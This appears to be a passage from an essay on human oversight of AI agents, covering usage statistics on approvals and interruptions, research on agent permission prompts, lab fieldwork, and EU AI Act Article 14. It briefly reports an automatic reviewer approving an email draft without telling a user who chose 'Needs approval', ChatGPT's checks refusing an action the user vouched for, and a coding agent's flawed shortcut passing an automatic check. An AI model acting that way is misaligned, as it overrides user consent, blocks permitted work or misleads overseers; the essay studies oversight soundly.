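Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), an earlier study of usage, examined how supervision changes with experience. New users let the agent run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40%. Over the same range of experience, the share of turns (stretches of work between the agent starting and stopping) that users interrupted rose from 5% to about 9%. Anthropic concludes that experienced users have moved from approving each step to watching and intervening, which would be a change from a human in the loop to a human on the loop.

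The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* describes the same figures less favourably, saying that experienced users "don't intervene much more often". Both descriptions are fair, because the interruption rate nearly doubled but more than nine in ten turns still ran without interruption. An interruption also doesn't necessarily mean that the user caught an error. Users most often interrupted to supply missing context or a correction (32%), and in 17% of cases because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Others had got what they needed. People who reach 750 sessions are also those for whom the agent works well, so experience may not be what changed their behaviour.

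The agent also stopped itself to ask questions. On the most complex tasks it did so more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than people interrupted it. These stops do not require anyone to be watching, but they help only if the agent detects its own uncertainty and receives a correct answer. A Waymo car correctly stopped to ask about a school bus but received the wrong answer. Anthropic acknowledges that its agent may stop at the wrong moments.

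A separate sample covers nearly a million actions by agents that other companies had built on Anthropic's models. Some form of human involvement was visible for 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on the most complex ones. People were therefore less involved where mistakes were probably hardest to see. Only 0.8% of the actions appeared irreversible, but that is still about 8,000 actions. An AI model classified the actions, and Anthropic cannot see what checks its customers carry out elsewhere.

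A permission setting does not always guarantee that a person decides. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) examined five commercial agents in May and June 2026. With Claude set to "Needs approval", an automatic reviewer sometimes approved an action without telling the user. In the paper's example, it let Claude create an email draft. A draft does little harm, but a user who believes that nothing happens without their consent has no reason to check. ChatGPT's automatic checks were cautious, refusing an action even after the user had vouched for it. These products change every few weeks, so the details may already be out of date.

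*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) accepts that people cannot approve every action in a long chain. It recommends requiring human decisions at set points, chosen by how risky and reversible the action is, and relaxing the requirement as an agent proves reliable. This is expert opinion, not a test of the arrangement, but Anthropic's figures partially support it. If an agent takes 200 actions and asks about only the four that could do lasting damage, its user stays in the early part of the session, where testers caught 17% of dangerous commands, compared with 5% later. The early rate is more than three times as high but still poor. Reliability is also hard to prove for rare errors, since an agent can behave well in thousands of routine tasks before it meets one that leads to such an error.

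### What fieldwork adds

*The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026), a report from the research institute Data & Society, is based on observations of people overseeing automated systems. Most of the evidence comes from a computational biology laboratory where researchers were testing coding agents on ordinary scientific tasks. A few closely observed cases can show how an error gets past a competent person, which an error rate alone does not explain. The report gives no error rates because so few cases cannot show how common a problem is.

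In one task, an agent had to calculate how fast a group of fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off. It should have calculated an average for each fly and then averaged those, but it used a single fly to represent the group. By chance, that fly's speed was close to the group's average, so the answer fell within the permitted range and passed the automatic check. Researchers found the error only when they examined the agent's method. If they had checked only the result, they would have trusted the same method on other flies, where it could have been badly wrong.

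Even a trivial task can give a supervisor a lot to read. Passi and Singh cite a system of five cooperating agents that exchanged 90 messages, totaling 7,230 words, to find out which two birthplaces of American presidents are farthest apart from west to east. Reading those messages at 250 words a minute takes about 29 minutes, and most people could answer the question themselves in less time.

The laboratory's lead researcher had a better way to check another task, classifying a fly's leg movements. He plotted the positions of the left and right front legs. These alternate when a fly walks, so he could see at a glance whether the analysis still made sense. The check takes seconds, but only an expert would have thought of it. It would also miss some errors, such as the agent shifting every label by one video frame.

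The report concludes that supervisors need to know what the system can do, see what it is doing, have control over it, and have the chance to intervene in time. Companies tend to provide pause buttons and prompts for intervening, but neglect the first two needs. The argument is persuasive for work where experts can recognise a bad method. In simpler jobs, such as deleting files, a technical limit would often help more than informing the user better.

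### What European law expects of the overseer

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk, such as those that screen job applicants or assess creditworthiness. Developers must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand the systems' abilities and limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret and override the output, and bring the systems to a safe halt with a button or similar procedure. The Act excludes military systems and leaves cars mostly to vehicle-safety law, so the article would cover few of the machines in the incidents from 2003 to 2026.

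The duties do not apply yet. An amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

The evidence partly supports the article's expectations, since understanding seems to help. People with more background in AI made better use of its advice in Horowitz and Kahn's experiment, and people who were good at the task improved on the AI in the meta-analysis. But explanations alone had no significant effect in the meta-analysis, so a developer who supplies a clear manual and explains every output may satisfy the wording of the law without improving operators' decisions.

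Fewer prompts and a habit of answering before seeing the machine's advice are more promising safeguards than awareness of automation bias, because they change the task and do not rely on the overseer's self-control. None of these experiments tested whether people who know about the bias resist it better. However, Anthropic's testers knew they were being assessed, which should have made them more careful, and most still approved the dangerous command.

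The requirement for a stop that ends in a safe state is the most concrete of the three. It covers the fifth condition for a useful intervention, which companies often overlook. The requirement would be more useful if it included a time limit, since the median turn in Claude Code lasts only about 45 seconds.

Article 14 generally requires two competent people to separately confirm a match when a system identifies someone remotely from their face or other physical features. Two reviewers who each caught 13.6% of errors, as Anthropic's testers did, would together catch about 25% if they erred independently, and fewer if the same picture misled both. But face matching is a different task, and trained staff may be much better at it.

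Defenders of the article can point out that it asks developers to make oversight possible and does not promise that overseers will catch everything. It also requires the measures to suit the risk, so a regulator could demand more. One useful demand would be for companies to plant harmless errors in their overseers' normal work and report what share the overseers catch, both at the start of a shift and after an hour. Anthropic measured its own catch rate by changing the text of one prompt per session.
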